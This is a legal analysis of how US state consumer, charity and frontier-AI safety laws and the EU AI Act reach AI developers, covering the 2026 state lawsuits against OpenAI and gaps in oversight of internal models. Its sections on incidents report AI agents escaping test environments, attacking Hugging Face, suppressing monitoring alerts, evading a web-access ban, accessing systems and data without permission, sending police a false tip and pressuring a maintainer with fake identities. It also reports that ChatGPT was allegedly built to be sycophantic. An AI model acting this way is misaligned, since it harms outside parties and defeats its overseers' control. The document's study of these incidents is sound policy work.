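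If a charity in Seattle published free model weights and falsely claimed that an outside laboratory had tested them for safety, the FTC would have great difficulty suing it. Florida's attorney general could probably sue, because Florida law covers both nonprofits and free distribution. To sue, the Kansas attorney general would have to find something the charity sold or was trying to sell.

A state court also needs jurisdiction over the developer, which is doubtful if the developer only uploads a file to a public website. California is testing its reach over publishers of files in a case about 3D-printed guns. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names Gatalog Foundation, a Florida corporation associated with designs for these guns, and relies partly on section 17200. But it also relies on a California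 law written for gun-making code, and California has no equivalent consumer law for model weights.

California's law is the best fit of the five for work that stays inside a company, because it covers business practices, and a business practice doesn't need a customer. The Texas, Florida and Kansas laws require some kind of trade.

### The eight lawsuits of October 14

On October 14, 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage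 people to hurt themselves.

The attorneys general belong to both major parties. Kris Kobach of Kansas said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath," the Free Press Journal reported.

Most of this is ordinary consumer law. ChatGPT is a product with millions of users, and the states object to how OpenAI built it and what it told those users. The FTC could have brought much the same case against the operating company.

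West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities in Mason County Circuit Court. The News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026) names one as OpenAI Global LLC. Suing all eight makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the state chose the wrong entity, but West Virginia must still show what each one did.

All eight states rely on their consumer protection laws and also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health, safety or comfort. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which regulates how online services treat minors.

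The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to stop OpenAI from making misleading safety claims. Some also want OpenAI to delete personal information that it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, Mint reported.

States differ in their maximum penalties and in how their courts count violations. The Kansas act allows up to $10,000 per violation, and Iowa's consumer fraud law allows up to $40,000. In Iowa, however, repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create more violations. That rule matters a good deal for a chatbot because OpenAI may have shown the same claim to every user in the state.

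The threat of a large payment may be enough to make a company settle. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the eight suits followed a $16.7 billion settlement of social media addiction claims against Facebook. By the blog's unofficial count, OpenAI already faced around 80 injury and state lawsuits.

#### Incidents that involved no customer

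The states also cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI as evidence of how OpenAI manages risk, according to Mint. An incident such as the attack on Hugging Face didn't involve a sale to anyone in Kansas or Iowa, so it would be hard to treat as a consumer protection violation by itself.

An agent's escape from an internal test could still help prove a violation involving ChatGPT. If OpenAI told parents that it had its technology under control, its records of such escapes could show that it knew otherwise. OpenAI would reply that an experimental agent without the usual safeguards proves little about a chatbot that has them. A judge could admit the incidents as evidence of what OpenAI knew but refuse to impose a separate penalty for them.

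### Whether a court could restrict self-improving models

Some of the states asked courts for a much more unusual order, which would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Roughly, an aligned model does what people want for the reasons they want. The worry is that a model that isn't aligned could help build a more capable successor with the same fault, and that people would lose control of the process.

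Courts can sometimes prohibit more than the exact conduct that broke the law. Federal judges have banned from the debt relief industry people who ran frauds in it, because they might otherwise have started again with a different script. Iowa's law similarly lets a court issue the orders needed to prevent a prohibited practice.

But the order has to be connected to the violation. If Iowa proves that OpenAI falsely advertised ChatGPT as safe for children, a judge could stop the advertisements, require warnings and perhaps order changes to how the chatbot treats minors. Stopping OpenAI's researchers from building a self-improving model would not prevent another false advertisement. To get that order, the states would have to show that self-improvement caused the harm to ChatGPT's users or was likely to cause more of it. Their main allegations are about OpenAI's decision to make the chatbot agreeable.

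A broken promise to customers would provide a closer connection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists AI self-improvement among the risks OpenAI tracks. If OpenAI had told customers that it would not develop models capable of self-improvement without proven safeguards, and then developed them anyway, a state could call the promise deceptive. Even then, OpenAI could comply with an ordinary order by no longer making the promise.

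Public nuisance is a better basis for the request because it concerns danger to the public and doesn't depend on a purchase. Courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids. Both cases concerned products that had already injured people. To stop an activity before it does harm, a state generally must prove that the harm is very likely, and experts disagree widely about the risk from self-improving models.

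OpenAI would also object to the wording, because an injunction must make clear what a company has to do, and there is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values. A judge could instead require specific evaluations by an outside body, but would then be writing an AI safety standard with very little guidance from a consumer statute.

OpenAI does its research mainly in California, and the Supreme Court held in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. Montana has a strong interest in what ChatGPT tells children there, but a much weaker claim to decide which experiments a company may run in San Francisco.

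For these reasons, a court is unlikely to grant the order under a consumer statute alone. OpenAI could agree to a version of it in a settlement, because a company can accept duties that a court might not impose. A ban seems less realistic than an agreement to let outsiders test a self-improving model before OpenAI uses it more widely.

### Other state cases against OpenAI

Florida sued four months before the other eight. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed in Highlands County on June 1, names five OpenAI entities, including the OpenAI Foundation, and chief executive Sam Altman. Unlike the FTC, Florida doesn't first have to show that the Foundation operates for profit, but it still has to connect the Foundation to trade or commerce and to the alleged conduct.

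PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Florida sued under its consumer statute and also brought claims for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. These other claims matter because the consumer statute excludes claims for injury and death.

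Florida also wants to bar OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. These requests are much closer to a normal consumer remedy than a limit on research would be.

Texas's attorney general later sued OpenAI and Altman in state court, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

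Meanwhile, other states were investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported that 15 states had jointly demanded answers (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A state can ask such questions before it knows whether anyone in the state suffered a loss.

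#### California's case about testing

On November 16, the California Attorney General sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The suit concerns OpenAI's tests rather than its product, and it deals directly with the problem the other states mostly avoid.

The state could make a different argument under each of the three words in section 17200. "Fraudulent" covers statements likely to deceive the public, such as OpenAI's alleged assurances about secure test environments. "Unfair" could cover the careless testing, though California courts have not agreed on a single standard for unfairness. "Unlawful" lets California rely on violations of other laws. The state could point to its computer crime law, which prohibits unauthorized access to someone else's system, but that law generally requires the person to act knowingly, and OpenAI says that no human directed its agents to attack.

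The state's other claim is public nuisance. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The complaint extends this to governments, businesses and anyone else who relies on an internet-connected computer. The state therefore doesn't need to show that a particular customer lost money, but it must show that the danger is unreasonable and affects a considerable number of people.

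California has asked for $2,500 per violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the judge counted each misleading statement that reached a Californian. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

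California alleges that, before it sued, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and would continue to work with the attorney general. The lawsuit gives the state another way to ask for the records, because a party to a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other side.

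California may pursue AI developers other than OpenAI. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

When the state sued, no court had decided whether OpenAI broke California law or created a nuisance. If the claims succeed, they will show that a state consumer statute can cover an AI test that had no customer.

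### Supervising charities

An attorney general can also act against a nonprofit developer without using consumer law. State law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting a charity's purpose and assets, because a charity has no shareholders who can sue directors for wasting its money, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or too hard to identify to bring a suit themselves.

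Section 12598 of California's Government Code makes the state attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charities, and the FTC has no comparable power. The attorney general can examine a charity's records and sue directors who use its assets for private benefit. In serious cases, a court can remove directors or transfer the assets to another charity.

Charity supervision has a different aim from consumer protection. It would let Washington's attorney general step in if the Allen Institute for AI spent donations on private gifts for its directors, but not simply because one of its models gave bad medical advice, unless releasing the model also breached the directors' duties. Courts usually accept decisions that directors made honestly and with reasonable care, even if they turn out badly.

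### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

Delaware has authority over the OpenAI Foundation because the foundation is incorporated there, and California does because the foundation holds charitable assets there. OpenAI therefore needed both states' attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted them to refuse. In its September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the group argued that the nonprofit had become little more than a "rubber stamp" for the company. It asked that the nonprofit be dissolved and its assets transferred to independent charities. Failing that, it wanted whatever the nonprofit was paid for giving up the cap on investors' profits to go to independent charities.

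The attorneys general imposed conditions instead. In October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement that, because of commitments from OpenAI, she did not object to the restructuring. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

The main safety term requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. They may not weigh it against shareholders' financial interests, as they normally would. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

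The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can review how the company develops and releases models, require precautions, and stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more Foundation director was supposed to have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

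These terms apply to work before release, which consumer law covers poorly. If agents kept escaping from test environments, the committee could demand better isolation without finding an injured consumer. But the power to halt a release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during a test.

#### How the states could enforce the terms

An attorney general's authority over the company is mostly indirect. Not For Private Gain (2025) is a letter that a group of legal experts and AI safety advocates, including a former OpenAI employee, sent to the two offices before the agreements. It argued that the states could supervise the charity's board but could not directly control a public benefit corporation that put profit first. Large shareholders could sue, but the group knew of no reported case in which any had enforced such a company's public purpose.

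The letter recommended that the company's directors owe their main duty to the mission. The October agreements adopted this only for safety and security.

If the company ignored a demand from the safety committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors or sue them as a shareholder. If the Foundation did nothing, an attorney general could ask a court to find that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties. California could also try to enforce its memorandum as a contract. And if OpenAI publicly claimed to be following the terms when it wasn't, California could call the claim deceptive under section 17200.

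The Foundation's board is the weak point in this oversight, because directors who also sit on the company's board may be reluctant to challenge decisions they helped make. If they failed to act, an attorney general would have to prove that they breached their duty rather than misjudged a difficult technology.

Advocates want California to review the terms again before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The Economic Security Project asked Attorney General Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments and whether its governance protected against conflicts of interest. The structure will be harder to change once thousands of new investors have bought shares expecting it to remain.

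California's November lawsuit does not appear to use the state's power over charities. Its caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but no charity statute. If the evidence shows that the Foundation's safety committee knew about repeated escapes and did nothing, Bonta could also bring a charity case. He would not have that option against a developer such as Google, which no charity controls.

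### The threat of federal preemption

Congress can displace state law on AI, and the federal government has tried to limit the states' role. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 displaces state laws that require AI systems to change truthful answers. The FTC proposed a policy statement in response in July 2026. Neither document repeals a state law, because a president cannot do that by executive order and the FTC's statement would only set out the agency's reading of the law.

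General consumer protection statutes are less vulnerable to federal preemption than AI-specific laws, because a state ban on lying about a product rarely conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits the same conduct.

The White House drew a similar line in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress. It proposed letting states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety against AI developers, but not regulate how developers build AI. Most of the eight states' claims about ChatGPT would probably survive such a law, but their request to restrict self-improving models would be at serious risk of being blocked. OpenAI could argue that California's case about testing was also an attempt to regulate development.

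By December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. The lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) wrote on December 4 that the eight attorneys general had not waited for federal rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that AI companies would get "no liability shield" for safety risks, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. But Congress could pass a preemption law while the states' lawsuits are pending, and whether it affected them would depend on its wording.

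## AI safety statutes that do not depend on a consumer

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for the most capable AI models. These laws apply to anyone who trains a large enough model, including developers that don't sell anything or seek a profit. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much broader but also has special rules for powerful models.

California's SB 53 was the first law of this kind in the country. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB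 315 takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but gives developers until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a "person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the same developer. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform that many operations. New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

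Since the test is training, a developer can have legal duties before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

These statutes do not exempt nonprofits, so a court would not have to decide whose profit an organization serves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has nearly the same definition. SB 53 doesn't define the word, but lawyers ordinarily treat a nonprofit corporation as a person.

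The rules for universities vary by state. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research. SB 53 has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, so Stanford would have to comply if it trained a large enough model. The University of California could argue that a public body is not a "person" under SB 53. In 2006 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from public school districts under the state's False Claims Act. In Illinois, the word "nongovernmental" probably excludes state universities.

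For now, whether these laws apply depends more on the amount of computation used to train a model than on the developer's legal form. The Allen Institute for AI trained its largest Olmo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over 1% of the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 is also well below the threshold, since the same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for its base model and the extra training was comparatively small. Both developers could train larger models in future, but these state laws would not have applied to R1, the Chinese model that reached the top of Apple's US store.

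The EU sets its main threshold lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than this to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and neither test depends on revenue.

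| Law | Nonprofits and universities | Internal deployment | Free open-weight releases | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, though state universities could object | Yes, but most duties fall on large developers | Yes | Not excluded, but the law doesn't define its reach outside California |
| New York RAISE Act | Nonprofits yes; New York universities exempt for academic research | Yes, mostly for large developers, if the model has a link to New York | Yes, with the same link | Yes, with the same link |
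| Illinois SB 315 | Nonprofits and private universities yes; state universities probably not | Yes, but most duties fall on large developers | Yes, unless the release is mainly for research on the model | Not excluded; registration depends on activity in Illinois |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they supply models commercially or put AI systems into service; pure scientific research exempt | Sometimes, and the limits are unsettled | Yes, with fewer duties below the systemic-risk level | Yes, if they supply the EU market or use a system there |

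The state answers apply only to models above 10²⁶ operations. The EU answers concern general-purpose models.

### A laboratory with billions of dollars and no revenue

The state laws have a second threshold, which determines how much a developer has to do. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

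Under SB 53, every frontier developer must report certain safety incidents and publish basic facts about a model when releasing it. Frontier developers may not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting it. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, tell the state about risks from internal use, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Only large developers can receive civil penalties.

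Suppose a company in San Francisco raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. It uses the model for AI research and sells nothing. Money that investors pay for shares isn't revenue, so the company's only revenue might be about $100 million in interest.

The company is a frontier developer but not a large one, so SB 53 doesn't require it to have a safety framework or to tell California how it assesses the risks of using the model internally. Because it hasn't released the model, it doesn't have to publish anything about it either. It must still report a serious incident within 15 days, but the law provides no penalty if it doesn't.

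The attorney general might still be able to penalize smaller developers under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, so he could argue that violating SB 53 is an unlawful practice. The company would reply that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large developers.

A nonprofit could also fall below the threshold, though this is harder to predict because none of the three laws defines "gross revenues". If the $3 billion had been a gift to a charity, it might count as revenue, since charities usually report donations that way. But the gift would count only in the year after the charity received it. If the charity then lived on savings and investment income of $150 million a year, it would stop being a large developer while still running the same model.

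California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, but a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. The legislature seems to have recognized this, because it found that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, partly to make sure that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. The San Francisco company would fit that description much better than it fits a revenue test.

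### What California requires in place of an injured consumer

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The victims can be anyone, but a chatbot that hurts thousands of people in separate incidents would not meet this definition, so SB 53 doesn't replace consumer law for ordinary harms.

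#### Reports on internal use

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. Its safety framework must also explain how it manages those risks, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it.

The developer then has to follow the framework. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Breaking a safety promise in the framework is itself a violation of SB 53, so the attorney general doesn't have to show that the broken promise was likely to matter to customers, as the FTC would under Section 5. But the developer writes its own framework, and a vague one is easy to follow. New York tries to reduce that problem by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle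 each subject.

The reporting duty also has a weakness, because a developer only has to summarize the assessments it has made, and one that assesses little has little to report. The developer's framework should commit it to making assessments, but the developer decides how many to make and how thorough they are. California lets the developer choose a different reporting schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the state in writing. In New York and Illinois, the agency has to agree to a different schedule.

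The public won't see these summaries because all three states exempt them from public records laws.

#### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework.

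This rule doesn't specify an audience, so a false answer to a journalist or a legislative committee could break it, even if nobody who heard the answer would ever buy the product. It could apply to a company like the one in San Francisco, although the state couldn't seek a penalty under SB 53.

A court would have to decide what "materially" means here. The consumer law test is based on a customer's choice, which makes little sense for a statement to a legislature. A judge would probably ask instead whether the statement could affect how people understood or responded to the danger.

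SB 53 excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, whereas an honest mistake is no defence to a deception claim under the FTC Act. SB 53 covers only claims about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told people that its test environments were secure, California would have to connect that claim to a catastrophic risk. It could probably do so for agents that were good at hacking, because an autonomous cyberattack is one of the dangers the law lists.

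#### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or physical injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from someone tampering with or stealing its weights. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

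The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit easily. There are no reports that it injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. The agents escaped from their test environment, but that isn't necessarily deception. OpenAI later reported that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, which is a closer match, but the state would still have to show that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack if it wasn't a critical safety incident, even though the law was in force and covers internal use. California might still have a case under the statute if OpenAI failed to follow its own framework during the tests.

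New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way but give developers 72 hours to report them, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has happened. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### Free releases and foreign developers

The three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This definition fits publishing weights, and it doesn't mention price. A laboratory that gave away a frontier model would therefore have to publish the same report as one that charged for it. A large laboratory would also have to include its assessment of catastrophic risk.

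The definition excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Illinois adds "researching" to these exclusions, so a developer could argue that Illinois law didn't require it to publish a report for a release limited to researchers. The weights might still leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did.

A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's published model would rarely be a frontier developer, because the California and New York definitions require the start-up itself to use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Small models that imitate larger ones may also be exempt. The original RAISE Act covered these "distilled" models, but lawmakers removed them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

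Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documentation otherwise required. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, so a very large model doesn't qualify even if it is free. This is more targeted than the EU's consumer rules, which exclude much free software whatever its size.

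None of the four laws excludes foreign developers. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", which would include a Chinese chatbot above the threshold with users in Brooklyn. MultiState suggests that this geographic limit could help the act survive a claim that New York is regulating commerce in other states. The limit also excludes a model that a company in Texas uses only in its own offices there. California's law doesn't clearly apply to that model either, because courts generally presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders unless the legislature indicates otherwise.

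A state would have as much trouble as the FTC collecting a penalty in China. The EU has an advantage because it requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they supply a model there, which gives the regulator someone to contact. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from this requirement.

### When a private model counts as being on the EU market

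The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider has put a model on the market. That normally means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. It isn't clear that a company that keeps a model to itself has done this. A charity can argue that it isn't acting commercially, but under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, nonprofits sometimes do act commercially, and this is decided case by case.

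The best argument for covering internal models comes from the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is roughly a model built into something people can use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, set it out in three steps, relying on an earlier analysis by Matteo Pistillo:

1. A provider puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, so it doesn't need an outside customer.
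2. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a provider's model as being on the market once the provider has built it into a system and put that system into service.
3. Before employees can do much with a model, the company usually has to connect it to tools and data. That makes it part of a system, so most internal models in regular use would come under the Act.

The argument is plausible but less secure than Kwon and Casper suggest. Recital 97 also excludes a model that its provider uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot may well be essential, but one used only to test ideas for a future model probably isn't. A recital can also help a court interpret the Act but can't create a duty by itself.

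It also matters where staff use the system. A California company whose staff use a model only in San Francisco hasn't put a system into service in the EU, but it may have if its engineers in Dublin use it too.

#### The research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. It shouldn't cover a model that speeds up the development of a commercial product, because science isn't its only purpose. That seems right given the word "sole", but the boundary is untested.

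Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. A company could argue that its internal model is always in development. Kwon and Casper respond that the exemption ends once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. Their argument is stronger for a system that hundreds of employees rely on every day than for one that a small team is still testing.

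The EU has another way to address internal risk if the developer later sells the model there. Companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

### Three gaps in the oversight of internal models

Kwon and Casper reviewed the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill in Congress by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. They worried about internal AI systems, which often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones, such as permission to change a company's code or start training runs. They found that it was often unclear which internal uses the rules covered, that companies assessed models at fixed moments although the models kept changing, and that regulators lacked the information to check.

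#### Unclear scope

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. The state laws rule out that broader reading by requiring that deployment involve a third party, and they address internal use separately.

A large developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. None of the three states defines that word. Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could use this ambiguity to delay a review, but it could not claim that internal models are outside the law, because the duty to send summaries applies to any internal use.

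#### Assessments at one moment

A company that sells a model usually releases it in versions, and each release is a natural time to check it, but internal models can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, even though no single change met the company's own definition of a substantial modification.

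The current texts don't solve this. The state laws let each developer decide what counts as a substantial modification, and quarterly summaries can be months out of date. The EU's Code is stronger as written, because it ties new assessments to changes such as additional tools or computing power, but the developer still judges whether a change matters.

#### What regulators don't know

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department could not request them for a model it didn't know existed. The bill's ban on releasing models that don't comply would not affect a model that the developer keeps inside the company.

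The RAISE Act partly addresses this by making large developers register with the state and renew every two years. Illinois requires annual renewal and will publish a list of registered developers. The penalty for not registering in Illinois is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a large developer. Neither register shows which models a company uses internally or what those models can do.

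At the start of 2026, Kwon and Casper found no way in either state law for an independent body to verify what developers reported. Illinois has since passed a requirement that large developers, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on frameworks, reports and internal use. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

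The audit requirement is the biggest improvement on the texts that Kwon and Casper studied. But the auditor checks whether a developer complies with its framework, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak one. The audit happens only once a year and doesn't apply to companies below the revenue threshold.

Employees may learn of a problem much sooner than an auditor. SB 53 and SB 315 protect employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. An engineer who notices a problem but has no safety role would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

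Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does inside a company, such as whether it does work the company relies on, instead of whether the company calls it research. Regulators would find a model's internal role hard to check. A limit based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to measure, but it could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. They also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies. That would be a powerful threat to OpenAI or Anthropic but would have little effect on a laboratory that has nothing to release.

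## Where frontier AI risk arises and how much of it falls in the gaps

Consumer law is weak on internal use, free releases, foreign developers and nonprofits. How much these gaps matter depends on how much of the damage from frontier AI is done to paying customers of American companies. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that most of it isn't, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test and no customer took part. One case isn't enough to tell, but by late October 2026 developers and outside researchers had disclosed enough other incidents to check.

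### The incidents of 2026

The table lists incidents in which a developer confirmed that its model had done something unintended to a website, computer system or person outside the company. Most appear in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which ends on October 23. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) covers Anthropic's fourth intrusion, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) covers the wiki case. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four more OpenAI cases, all from June.

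| Developer | What its model did | Outside party | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face | Company | 1 |
| OpenAI | Entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Government | 1 |
| OpenAI | Used US securities regulator and Census Bureau websites in unexpected ways | Government | 1 |
| OpenAI | Posted on a long-dormant German software wiki | Wiki operators | 1 |
| OpenAI | Changed an organization's internal system and copied non-public data | Organization | 1 |
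| OpenAI | Copied hospital-bed data from a government site that had refused the request | Government | 1 |
| OpenAI | Used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | Wallet owner | 1 |
| OpenAI | Used outside services to get around a ban on web access | Service operators | 1 |
| Anthropic | Entered four organizations' systems | Organizations | 4 |
| Anthropic | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | Government | 1 |
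| Anthropic | Used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer | Individual | 1 |
| Google | Broke into three companies | Companies | 3 |
| Meta | Broke into one company | Company | 1 |

All 18 incidents came from for-profit American companies, and none began with a free release of weights. So three of the four weak points in consumer law, those involving nonprofits, foreign companies and free releases, account for none of these incidents. The FTC's difficulty with all 18 is that, as far as anyone has reported, no customer was using the model.

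In 14 of them the model acted on a company, another organization or a government body that was not buying anything from the developer. The FTC would have to find consumers who were injured as a result, and sometimes there seem to be none. The Australian government, for instance, said OpenAI's agent had reached no personal information in the Medicare portal.

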